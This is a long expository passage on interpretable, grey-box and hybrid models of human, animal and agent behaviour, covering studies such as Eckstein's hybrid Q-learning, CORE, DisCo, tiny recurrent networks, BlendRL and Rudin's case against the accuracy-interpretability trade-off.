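| First hybrid | Latest reward and old Q-value, in any formula | 60.8% |
| Context hybrid | The same, plus the Q-values of the other pictures | 65.4% |
| Memory hybrid | Latest reward and a flexible memory of earlier rewards | 68.3% |
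| Unconstrained network | Everything that has happened so far | 68.3% |

The first hybrid did no better than the hand-built model, and the formula it learned was close to the original straight-line one. This failure was useful because the hybrid tested practically all the curved versions of the Q-learning formula at once, which psychologists could have spent years trying out. The hybrid didn't improve on the hand-built model because the formula had too little information.

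The memory hybrid matched the unconstrained network despite still being quite restricted. Its reward part received no information about which picture a person had chosen, and its habit part received none about rewards. The model simply added their outputs, and the values of unchosen pictures faded at a steady rate.

### What the memory hybrid revealed

In Q-learning, one number both summarizes past rewards and guides the next choice. The memory hybrid separates these roles by valuing the chosen picture using the latest reward and using its memory to determine how much the size of that reward matters.

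Eckstein and colleagues worked this out by feeding the trained reward network different rewards and memories and recording the Q-values it produced. Larger rewards gave higher Q-values along an S-shaped curve. The main component of the memory controlled how steep the curve was, so they called it reward sensitivity. Reward sensitivity rose a little after large rewards and fell a little after small ones. When it was high, people were especially likely to stay with a picture that had just given a large reward and leave one that had given a small reward. It was also related to how quickly people responded, although the model was not given response times.

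Some other components of the memory tracked only the last few rewards, while others tracked rewards over the whole session. The same reward also produced a higher Q-value late in a session than early, which could help explain why people explore at first and later settle on a picture.

Some of the hybrids also corrected a mistake that Q-learning makes about rising and falling rewards. Suppose a picture starts with a Q-value of 50 and α is 0.5. If it pays 40 and then 60, plain Q-learning gives it a value of 52.5. If it pays 80 and then 60, the value is 62.5. The model therefore predicts that people will prefer the picture whose payoff has just fallen. Real participants preferred the one whose payoff had risen, as if they expected the trend to continue. The context and memory hybrids predicted this preference correctly, but the first hybrid made the same mistake as Q-learning.

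The memory hybrid also behaved most like people when it played the game itself. People chose the same picture 6.9 times in a row on average, the memory hybrid 7.5 times and the first hybrid 4.5 times.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the memory hybrid doesn't use old Q-values because its designers withheld them, so this alone doesn't show that people ignore them. Stronger evidence is that the unconstrained network, which could have reconstructed these values, predicted no better than the hybrid. Second, the researchers fitted one model to everybody, so a flexible memory might help partly by capturing what kind of player someone is, not only how that person learns. Further analyses ruled this out as the explanation for the main results, but Eckstein and colleagues accept that it may have contributed to some of them.

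### A larger model built from principles of memory

Marcel Binz, the first author of the Centaur paper, has since tried a similar approach on a much larger scale. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, built a model called CORE from established ideas about memory. Like Centaur, it predicts people's choices from written records of experiments, but it passes each record through a stack of memories that store associations. Leaving out the matrix notation, each memory changes like this:

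new memory = fading × old memory + learning rate × (input − what the memory predicted)

The memory therefore stores mostly what it did not predict. This equation and the stack come from theory. Weights fitted to about 7 million human choices determine what the model looks up, how strongly it stores each input and how fast each association fades.

CORE predicted new sessions better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, with roughly 100,000 times fewer parameters. Binz and Schulz also ran CORE as a participant in the experiments, and it reproduced 50 of 67 effects from the original papers. With a single memory instead of a stack, it reproduced only 22. CORE did worst on language and social judgement, probably because it was trained only on psychology experiments.

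Because the equation has named parts, the researchers could look at the learning rates directly. Bayesian theories predict that learning should slow down as evidence builds up. In CORE, the learning rate fell in 15 of 17 experiments for the dimension with the largest consistent change, one of 128 in that layer. The pattern was weaker across the whole layer, where the rate fell on average across experiments in 89 of the 128 dimensions. The names identify the kind of operation each number controls, but to explain why CORE predicted a particular choice, someone would still have to find out what information the fitted weights make relevant.

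### Training on a theory first and on people second

In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) used theory as a starting point that the data could override. In one of their tasks, the number game, people see a few numbers from 1 to 100 produced by a hidden program and judge which others it might produce.

Suppose the program has produced 66 and 78. A Bayesian model assigns probabilities to many possible rules, including "even numbers", which allows 50 numbers, and "multiples of 6", which allows 16. If each allowed number is equally likely, the probability of getting these two numbers is (1/50)² under the first rule and (1/16)², about ten times higher, under the second. The model therefore gave "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" 0.05. People favored "multiples of 6" much less than the model did.

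Lake and colleagues first trained a neural network on 100,000 made-up games from the Bayesian model, until its answers were almost identical to the model's. They then trained it further on people's answers for 178 sets of numbers. For 51 new sets, the correlation between predictions and the share of people who said yes was 0.81 for the adjusted network, 0.66 for the Bayesian model and 0.54 for a network trained only on people's answers. The adjusted network also predicted best in three other tasks, in which people learned logical rules, categories and an invented language of instructions.

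The theory clearly helped when human data were scarce, but the improvement may not have required a neural network. The researchers also made the Bayesian model itself more flexible by fitting the weight of each rule, and the numbers each rule produced, to the data. In the number game, this version achieved about four-fifths of the network's improvement in log-likelihood. But it had more than 500,000 parameters, so it was not easy to interpret either.

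Lake and colleagues explained the adjusted network by describing its answers as a mixture of the original rules. For 66 and 78, "even numbers" now had a weight of 0.46. "Numbers ending in 6" also had some influence, although the Bayesian model excludes that rule because 78 doesn't end in 6. In the number game and the two tasks with rules and categories, people relied more on simple rules than the Bayesian theories had assumed.

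This description can only use rules that were already in the theory. If the network had learned a different rule, the mixture would show it as a combination of the theory's rules. The network can also miss things that people do. For example, it didn't predict that people who had seen 8, 80 and 48 would say yes to all the numbers in the 80s.

Strictly speaking, the finished network is a black box, because nothing forces it to keep following Bayes' rule. The theory still makes it easier to explain, because researchers know what the network did before the adjustment and can describe what changed.

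### Programs written by a language model

A language model can also propose the theory. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) describes DisCo, a system that prompts a language model to write short programs that predict people's choices. DisCo fits each program's parameters to data, scores the result and gives the best programs to the language model as examples for the next attempt. Each run tries 200 programs.

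The score is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L

The letters m and L mean the same as in the AIC, and a lower score is again better. The penalty for each parameter is ln n instead of 2, where n is the number of choices, so for 45 choices it is about 3.8.

A "Validator" rejects programs that draw random numbers, use information from the future or read the choice they are supposed to predict. A "Cleaner" has the language model remove program parameters that duplicate others or hardly vary between people.

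The Validator was necessary. One rejected program added a bonus to the option the participant had chosen and then calculated the probability of that choice. In one version of a planning task, Kwon and colleagues got an average BIC of 221 with both checks and 158 without them. A lower BIC normally indicates a better model, but the scores varied widely between runs, and almost 18% of the accepted programs used random numbers. Choosing programs by score alone would have meant picking some of the worst explanations.

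With the checks in place, DisCo improved on the hand-built models it started from:

| Task | Hand-built model | DisCo, starting from that model |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 255.2 | 221.3 |
| Learning | 76.1 | 74.5 |
| Recognition memory | 61.8 | 56.0 |

The researchers fitted the programs to the first half of each new participant's trials and computed these BIC scores on the second half. The result for memory depends on this split. When they fitted and scored the programs on all the trials, DisCo averaged 89.9 and the hand-built model 83.5.

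In the learning task, people chose among three options, and the best one changed every 15 trials. The hand-built model explains differences between people by how strongly they react to good and bad results. DisCo's best revision of it has a single learning rate and explains the differences by how fast people forget the options they haven't been choosing. It also makes a new prediction, that people will be slower to return to an option the longer they have left it alone.

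This is easy to understand and to test, but the scores are weak evidence for it. When DisCo started from random guessing, it scored 70.6 on average, and the best program it found had one learning rate and no forgetting. The difference from 74.5 roughly equals the penalty for one parameter, so the two kinds of program probably fit people's choices about equally well. An experiment testing the new prediction would be much better evidence.

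Programs can also describe individual mistakes. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied puzzles in which people see a few pairs of coloured grids, infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. A language model edited a few lines of a correct program, and the researchers kept the edited versions that reproduced a person's wrong answer exactly. They found such programs for about half of the wrong answers they analysed. These programs were usually simpler than the correct one, even after allowing for the method's tendency to shorten programs, which suggests that people oversimplify. But a typical wrong answer had two different programs that reproduced it, and at most one of these possible explanations can be how the person actually made the mistake.

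To get explanations in words, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, trained a language model to write out its reasoning and then predict what share of people would choose each of two gambles. Its predictions were about as accurate as those of a version that wrote no reasoning. When the researchers replaced the human choices with those of a simulated agent that always maximised its expected winnings, the written reasoning changed to fit the new choices. The reasoning therefore reflects the data to some extent, but it is still the language model's way of reaching a prediction, which may differ from how people decide.

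### Networks of one to four units

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, took another route to a readable model. They used ordinary recurrent networks but made them extremely small, often with only one to four units. A one-unit network carries a single number from each trial to the next. When an animal has two options, A and B, this number determines its preference:

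L = ln(probability of A / probability of B)

L is 0 when the animal has no preference and about 2.2 when it chooses A 90% of the time. Each trial has four possible outcomes, because the animal chooses A or B and either gets a reward or doesn't. The researchers can plot how much L changes after each outcome, so four curves describe the whole network.

For one monkey, the curves showed that unrewarded choices moved it back towards having no preference, as Q-learning predicts. A Bayesian learner who knew that one option was always better would instead take an unrewarded choice of A as evidence for B. The curves also bent where a simple Q-learning model has straight lines, which means the monkey's learning rate depended on how strong its preference already was.

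In a two-unit network, when an option gave no reward, its value drifted towards the value of the other option rather than towards zero, a pattern the standard models had missed. The researchers added this pattern to a Q-learning model, which then predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did. This approach closely resembles scientific regret minimisation, except that the two-unit network is small enough for researchers to see the missing pattern in it directly.

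Across six tasks with animals and people, the small networks predicted choices better than classical models with the same number of changing quantities, such as Q-values. But a network with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, compared with 2 to 10 for a typical classical model, and it needed between 500 and 3,000 trials from each animal before it predicted better. With fewer trials, the classical models were more accurate.

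Human participants in such experiments often complete only 150 to 200 trials. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large network on everyone's data, then trained a small one to imitate its predictions for each individual. With data from mice, this reduced the trials needed from 3,000 to 350. For people, the best small networks had 5 to 20 units, too many to describe with a few curves, so the researchers summarised them with regressions, which are useful but leave out some of what the networks do.

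These networks are small black boxes that people can understand, or "data-grey" in the chart by Boos and colleagues. The researchers used the same general-purpose structure for every task, and no theory determines what a unit stands for. The label matters because the researchers infer each unit's meaning from the curves, whereas in the memory hybrid the designers knew before training that one part would deal only with rewards and the other only with past choices.

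### A game player with rules and reflexes

The hybrids so far describe people and animals from outside. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, built one that makes its own decisions. In the Atari game Kangaroo, the player climbs ladders to rescue a young kangaroo while monkeys attack and throw coconuts. One half of the agent is a neural network that works from the image on the screen. The other half works from a list of the objects on the screen and applies rules such as these:

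- Go right if there is a ladder to the right on the same floor (weight 0.74).
- Go up if the player is on a ladder (weight 0.73).

A language model wrote the rules, and training set their weights. A second group of rules decides how much control each half gets. The network gets more when a monkey or a coconut is close, and the ladder rules get more when nothing is around. The final probabilities are a weighted average:

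policy = β × network's policy + (1 − β) × rules' policy

Suppose the rules give going right a probability of 1, while the network gives punching a probability of 0.8 and going right 0.2. If nothing is nearby and β is 0.1, the agent goes right with a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.92. A faithful explanation would be "it went right because there was a ladder on that side and no enemy nearby". If a monkey is close and β is 0.9, the agent punches with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The explanation is then "a monkey was close, so the network took over, and the network favoured a punch". This explains why the network was in control, but nothing in the rules explains why the agent punched.

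The agent scored 474 in Kangaroo, on a scale where 100 is a human player's score. The best purely neural agent in the comparison scored 98, and the best rule-based one scored 150. The agent also beat both kinds in two other games, though it scored below 100 in each.

### When the learned part does the work

The Kangaroo agent illustrates a general objection to grey-box models, that people may explain the theoretical part while the learned part makes the important decisions. The agent's rules cover walking to a ladder, which is rarely difficult, but the network takes over when a mistake could end the game. The network may also be doing something odd. Shindo and colleagues point out that neural agents playing the game Pong tend to follow the opponent's position instead of the ball's. A developer can at least report β for each action and check what each part would have done alone. If the rules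 alone would have led to a different action, they are not the reason for the one the agent took.

The objection is harder to answer when the theory and the network contribute to the same number. Suppose a modeller assumes that a shopper's interest in a product falls by w for every extra pound in price, and adds a network to capture whatever the theory leaves out. If price is also an input to the network, w could be 2 with the network adding nothing, or 5 with the network adding back 3 for every pound. Both versions make the same predictions, so w no longer measures how much the shopper cares about price.

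Modellers usually deal with this by penalising the network for contributing more than necessary. The estimate of w then depends partly on the penalty. *Deep Grey-Box Modeling With Adaptive Data-Driven Models* (2022) argues that modellers should check this effect and proposes a way to do so after training. A simpler remedy is to leave the price out of the network's inputs, just as the habit part of the memory hybrid receives no information about rewards. This makes w easier to interpret but can reduce accuracy if price and other features interact.

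The objection is correct about the source of the improvement in the study by Eckstein and colleagues. Learning the formulas while keeping the theory's inputs added almost nothing, and nearly all of the gain of 7.7 percentage points came from giving the networks more information and a memory. But the researchers also worked to explain the memory. They changed its contents, observed the effect on the Q-values and tested their interpretation on response times. Their account is less complete than an equation, but it is much more than they could have learned from the 68.3% alone.

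Another answer is to make the learned part readable as well. *Neural DNF-MT* (2025) describes a network that researchers can translate into a logic program after training. If the agent doesn't choose its actions at random, they can also edit the program and translate it back into a network. Translating the network leaves no part of the model unexplained if the program is short enough to follow.

What a grey-box model can explain also depends on whether the agent still uses the theory after training. In *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rules such as "pick up a key if it matches the colour of the door" steer an agent towards promising actions while it explores during training. Such a rule can help explain how the agent came to pick up matching keys. But if the trained agent chooses actions using its Q-network alone, it no longer applies the rule.

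Some designers accept that the learned part will remain unexplained and try to confine it to tasks nobody asks about. *Explaining Explaining*, by Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, describes a simulated drone and ground vehicle that look for a man's lost keys. Before starting, the vehicle asks him what the keys look like and where he last saw them. A panel on the screen shows that its plan for finding a lost object requires these details, and that the only information it has so far is that the object is a set of keys. Learned components handle tasks such as movement, and the researchers argue that it would be pointless to ask a robot exactly how it keeps its balance. That is reasonable for balance, but the panels also leave out how the robots search a space, and the man might well want to know, for example, why they searched the bedroom last.

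## Does a better explanation cost accuracy?

Writers on machine learning often treat accuracy and explanation as opposites, so that a developer who wants more of one has to give up some of the other. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a general pattern in which more accurate models are harder to interpret. The argument for a trade-off has three premises:

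1. Making a model follow a theory, or keeping it simple, lowers its accuracy.
2. The same constraint makes the model more understandable.
3. A person who has a more understandable model understands the agent better.

All three fail in some cases, for different reasons. If they always held, a developer could improve an explanation only by accepting a less accurate model.

"Accuracy" also has two meanings. For a model of a shopper, it means predictive accuracy, or how often the model forecasts her choices correctly. For a robot's own policy, it usually means task performance, such as how often the robot reaches the table. A constraint can reduce one without affecting the other, as happened with some of the Lunar Lander copies.

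### Rudin's case against the trade-off

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known criticism of the first premise in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. DARPA, a US defence research agency, had illustrated the conflict with a chart in which one falls smoothly as the other rises. Rudin points out that the chart used no data and had no units on its axes.

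Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of people's ages and past arrests. One example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm that searches for short rule lists produced this alternative:

- Predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20.
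- Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person has more than three prior offences.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and false alarms. The list also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If each entry on a form has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

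However, this example is weak evidence about complexity, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks people could understand it if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that secrecy brought no gain in accuracy. Her work on New York's electricity grid is better evidence. On a fixed set of records, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. The simpler models also helped engineers notice problems in the data, and correcting these problems improved the predictions significantly.

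### Why a simple model is often available

Rudin explains such results with the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for many different models fitting the same data about equally well. If thousands of models can predict a customer's orders from a café's records almost as well as the best model can, some of them are probably close to a simple formula. That formula will be readable and nearly as accurate as the best model.

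Whether a more explainable model is less accurate depends on how noisy the problem is. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) distinguishes noisy problems, such as predicting arrests, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, from problems where they can't, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language, which belong to the second group, but argues that they have made little difference to many noisy problems.

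She also thinks some comparisons exaggerate how much accuracy is lost with simple models, because the ones they use are too simple. In a linear model, each extra year of age has to change the predicted risk of arrest by the same amount. An additive model, which adds up one curve for each input, can let the risk fall with age and then level off, and a person can still read the curves.

Human choices are noisy, so simple models of people should do fairly well. The hand-built theory that Eckstein and colleagues tested was less accurate than their unconstrained network (60.6% versus 68.3%), but this was because the theory lacked a memory, not because it kept reward and habit separate.

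But a good fit is little evidence of how a person decides, as with the man at the drinks machine. A psychologist who picks a readable model from many equally accurate ones loses no accuracy but may still have the wrong explanation. Breiman similarly criticized statisticians who drew conclusions from a single well-fitting model.

### What Rudin's critics add

Some comparisons find that readable models are less accurate than black boxes. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the best black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model had 0.900. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 0.5. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of 16 classification tasks with drug data in which readable models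 were also less accurate, but by a limited amount.

The researchers who measured the AUCs suggest keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards. They built new predictors from the explanations alone and found them almost as accurate as the black box. Rudin would object that an explanation can predict well and still be unfaithful. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

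She also warns that a separate explanation gives developers a second model to debug. In the AUC study, for example, the researchers found while writing their software that the obvious way to read the output of LIME, a popular explanation method, reversed every explanation. They added an automatic test to catch the mistake, but a user who saw only the reversed explanations might not have noticed it.

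Other critics think interpretability requires extra work or computing time rather than a loss of accuracy. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) argues that developing an interpretable model takes specialist work, because somebody has to build knowledge of the subject into it. The paper also quotes physicists who do expect a loss of performance. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), one method produced much smaller decision trees than the usual algorithm but took up to a hundred times as long.

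Rudin agrees that readable models can take a lot of effort, and one of her formulas even puts a price on size. The algorithm looks for the model that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm will add a rule only if this reduces the error rate by more than one percentage point. A list with five rules and a 12% error rate scores 0.17, so it beats a list with ten rules and a 9% error rate, which scores 0.19. Removing more and more rules will eventually reduce accuracy, but Rudin claims that for many problems this happens only after the model has become small enough to read.

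### Readable and neural policies on the same tasks

For some agents, researchers can prove that using a readable policy doesn't reduce task performance. In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) studied an agent that walks around rectangular obstacles to a goal. They extended the edges of every obstacle into lines across the whole floor and drew two more lines through the goal. These lines divide the floor into rectangles with no obstacle edges inside them. They proved that some shortest route always goes to a corner of the current rectangle and then from corner to corner.

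A decision tree can therefore choose the best action in two stages. The first stage finds the rectangle. With ten obstacles, 21 vertical and 21 horizontal lines make 22 columns and 22 rows. Five yes-or-no questions are enough to find the column, since each halves the possibilities, and five more find the row. The second stage takes each of the rectangle's four corners and adds the distance to the corner and the distance from there to the goal. Three comparisons then find the smallest total.

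The proof works because a maze usually has several equally short routes, so the designer can choose one that is easy to describe. This resembles the Rashomon effect but doesn't require noise. The number of corners doubles with every added dimension, so the method is much better suited to moving across a floor than to controlling a robot with many joints. Mansour and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had found readable policies that perform as well as the neural ones for Go, chess or Atari games, though such policies might exist.

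On other tasks, researchers have to compare scores. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* covers ten control tasks, each with a trained network and a tree copied from it. On seven of them, the tree matched the network, beat it or came within about 10% of its reward. The losses were large for two simulated robots that have to run or walk. These are some of the average rewards:

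| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Swing up a two-part arm | −84 | −86 |
| Swim | 355 | 355 |
| Keep a pendulum upright | −174 | −207 |
| Walk on two legs | 3,917 | 1,815 |

These trees could have up to 1,024 leaves, however, so the table mostly compares networks with trees that are too big to read. The researchers pruned the trees and tested them again. On most tasks, reward fell gradually as the trees shrank, then dropped sharply. For one version of Lunar Lander, a tree with 1,024 leaves scored 236.5, one with 116 leaves scored 137.9 and one with 32 leaves scored 206.4. Scores varied so much between landings that the dip in the middle may be due to chance. The 32-leaf tree still passed 200, the score at which the task counts as solved.

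Kohler and colleagues compared trees with linear formulas and very small neural networks, and no type was best at every task. A small network offered the best balance of reward and readability in Lunar Lander, while a tree did in the video game Pong, where more complex copies failed. None of the simple policies solved Seaquest, a submarine game that the agent observes through 180 numbers. But Kohler and colleagues trained only about 400 copies for all their Atari games, compared with 35,000 for simple control tasks, so a more thorough search might find a readable policy that works.

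### More data and new conditions

How a constraint affects accuracy also depends on how much data the modeller has. Suppose a readable model has an average error of 4 + 100/n after n observations, and a black box has an error of 1 + 1,000/n. The first term is the error that remains however much data there is, and the second comes from having too little data. After 100 observations, the readable model is better, with an error of 5 compared with 11. The two are equal at 300. After 3,000, the black box is better, with an error of 1.3 compared with 4.0. If the readable model's theory were correct, its fixed error might also be 1, and the black box would never overtake it.

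These numbers are invented, but the tiny networks of Ji-An and colleagues showed the same pattern. They outperformed the classical theories only when there were enough trials.

A policy can also do well in training and fail when conditions change. Several researchers had reported that readable programs performed better than neural networks after such changes. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) re-examines these experiments. In one, a program and a neural network learned to drive a simulated racing car on one track and then drove on others. The network was faster where it had trained but crashed on every new track.

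Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the network crashed because it drove too fast. Its reward at each moment was

reward = β × V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V × |d|

V is the car's speed, θ the angle between the car and the track, and d the distance from the centre line. When the car points straight ahead, the reward simplifies to V × (β − |d|), so going faster increases the reward only while the car is less than β from the centre line. The researchers reduced β from 1 to 0.5, which made the network drive more cautiously.

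| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 (new) | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 |

Lap times are in minutes and seconds. Most of the cautious networks that had mastered a training track could also drive on the new ones, including all of those trained on Aalborg. But only 13 of 30 attempts produced a network that could complete G-Track-1, and only 4 of 15 produced one that could complete Aalborg. The program was therefore more reliable, but much of its apparent skill on new tracks came from driving slowly.

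In another set of tasks, the network's performance on larger grids depended on its inputs. A network given the whole grid solved small mazes perfectly but failed completely on larger ones. A simpler network given only the neighbouring squares and its own last move got perfect scores on the larger grids in four of five tasks, while the programs did so in two. The programs had always used limited inputs, so earlier comparisons had tested the inputs as well as the type of policy.

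Parking was harder for both. When the gap between the parked cars narrowed, the networks' success rate at getting out fell from 86% to 18%, and the programs' fell from 26% to 16%. The programs' rate fell less mainly because it was already low. A developer who expects conditions to change should therefore test a policy under the new conditions rather than assume that readable rules will transfer. The successful tests of physical models on altered devices don't contradict this, because those models included the property that changed.

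### Simple formulas and enormous trees

The second premise, that constraints make a model more understandable, can fail even if the model is tiny. One of the Ms. Pac-Man policies that Qian and Zhao wrote as a formula begins

7.37 + 0.000277x₂ − 0.000194x₄ − 0.0083x₅ …

and has five more terms. Anyone with a calculator could work out the result. But x₅ is no more informative to a player than feature 13 was in the Ms. Pac-Man tree, and she can't even tell which input matters most. A weight of 0.008 can change the result by 8 if its input ranges from 0 to 1,000, while a weight of 0.05 changes it by at most 0.05 if its input ranges from 0 to 1.

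*Explainable AI* (2021) therefore doesn't count a model with complex inputs as transparent, however simple its form. Developers can consider this when choosing inputs. *Improving Explanations* (2026) guides this choice with a scale of how understandable each input is.

Size can be an obstacle too, as with the flood gate. Suppose the maze is a warehouse with 1,000 rectangular shelves. The method of Mansour and colleagues needs only about 25 questions to choose an action, and the answers explain that action faithfully. But the lines divide the floor into about four million rectangles. A manager who wants to know where the robots are likely to get in each other's way can't find out by reading the tree, even though it is provably optimal and nothing in it is hidden. A map of the busiest routes would be less complete but much more useful to her.

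Even models that people usually call readable don't do best on every measure. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* mentions a set of criteria under which decision trees ranked low on interpretability. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* describes a study of real-world policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

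Rudin avoids this problem by defining an interpretable model as one whose form makes it useful to someone or matches what experts know about the subject. The premise is then nearly always true, but the developer has to find out which constraints are useful to the people who will read the model. A limit on the number of rules may not be useful to them.

### Transparent models and unnoticed mistakes

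*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the third premise in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some saw a model that used two facts about each flat, and others one that used eight. Half of each group saw the model's formula, and the other half saw only its output. The predictions were the same in every group for nearly all the flats, so differences in people's behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

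In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw ten practice flats and then twelve test flats. For each test flat, they guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group had no model.

People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, as the premise implies, but those who saw the eight-fact formula did worse than people who saw no formula.

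Being able to predict the model's output didn't help people use it. On ordinary flats, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better on average by copying it. Participants with the two-fact formula followed their model's predictions no more closely than those with the eight-fact black box, even though they were more confident that their model was right.

The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who saw a formula had the information to spot this error, but they corrected the model less than people who saw only its output. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

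Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, they added a note saying that the flat was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. People also corrected mistakes better when they had to estimate every price before they saw the model. Both remedies are easy to apply and leave the model and its accuracy unchanged.

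### Forecasting an agent's next move

Researchers have run similar tests with agents instead of flat prices. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) explained the behaviour of simulated rescue workers, treating their policies as black boxes. They copied each policy into a decision tree, found the path through the tree that led to the current action, and had a language model put that path into words.

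One agent, an engineer, clears rubble that may be hiding victims. It might either clear rubble as soon as it finds some or explore every room first. Both strategies sometimes lead to the same action, so a person who sees only that action can't tell which strategy the engineer is following. The path through the tree can reveal the strategy. If the path contains only questions about unexplored rooms, the engineer is probably exploring first.

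Zhang and colleagues checked 20 explanations of such ambiguous moves by agents that explored first. The language model named the right strategy in 90% of them when it was given the path, and in none when it was given examples of the agent's past behaviour instead. In a separate test with people, participants predicted the agent's next actions more accurately after reading explanations based on the path. They found these explanations about as helpful as those written by a human expert. The agent itself remained a black box, so improving the explanations did not reduce its task performance.

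This kind of explanation depends on a copy, which raises the question of how faithful the copy has to be. Baer, Zhang and colleagues varied the faithfulness of explanations in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). They showed 200 people graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, with highlighting on the part of each graph that supposedly decided its class. The highlighting matched the true part completely for one group and overlapped with it by 85%, 70% or 55% for the others. Participants practised on 20 graphs with the answers and then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more without them.

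People predicted less accurately when the highlighting had 70% overlap than when it matched perfectly, but a further drop to 55% made no difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance. Small improvements in faithfulness may therefore do little to improve people's predictions. They can still matter to an investigator, who needs to know the true cause. Some participants who predicted well described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the AI had used.

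### Liking an explanation and being able to use it

Ratings can't replace these tests. In the study by Baer and colleagues, people's ratings were related to how well they predicted the AI, but only when the highlighting was completely correct. Users of a real system usually can't check whether it is.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation. The 286 participants read short stories about imaginary people and answered 14 questions, such as what a character would probably do next. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question, and five of its suggestions were wrong. Depending on the participant's group, the agent either gave no explanation or explained its suggestions using, for example, a small decision tree, similar past cases or a table of probabilities. A counterfactual explanation described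 what would have had to be different for the second most likely answer to be right.

Participants then rated the explanations on a questionnaire with scores from 30 to 210. Counterfactuals averaged 177, decision trees 164, no explanation 158 and probabilities 145. Counterfactuals scored significantly higher than no explanation, but decision trees, the most obviously readable kind of model in the study, did not.

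The groups did not differ significantly, however, in how many questions they answered correctly, how much they trusted the agent or how often they followed its advice, right or wrong. Across all participants, higher ratings correlated with greater trust (0.56) but only very weakly with correct answers (0.15). With about 36 people in each group, the study could have missed small effects. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, so the results apply to styles of explanation and not to models that actually produced the suggestions.

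### Measuring the cost for a particular agent

Rudin proposed that any organisation introducing a black box for important decisions should have to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The same rule could apply to agents. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two policies for a delivery robot. A neural network completes 98% of deliveries, and the best decision tree anyone has found completes 96%. The hospital then knows that choosing the tree would mean two fewer completed deliveries in every 100, at least until somebody finds a better tree.

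It also needs to know what the tree would gain. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a suitable test for language models. People predict a model's answers first without and then with its explanations, and the benefit is

gain = share predicted correctly with explanations − share predicted correctly without them

A negative result means the explanations misled people. The instructions tell participants to predict the model's answer, not the one they believe is right. Otherwise, someone who knows the subject could score well when the model is accurate, without understanding the model.

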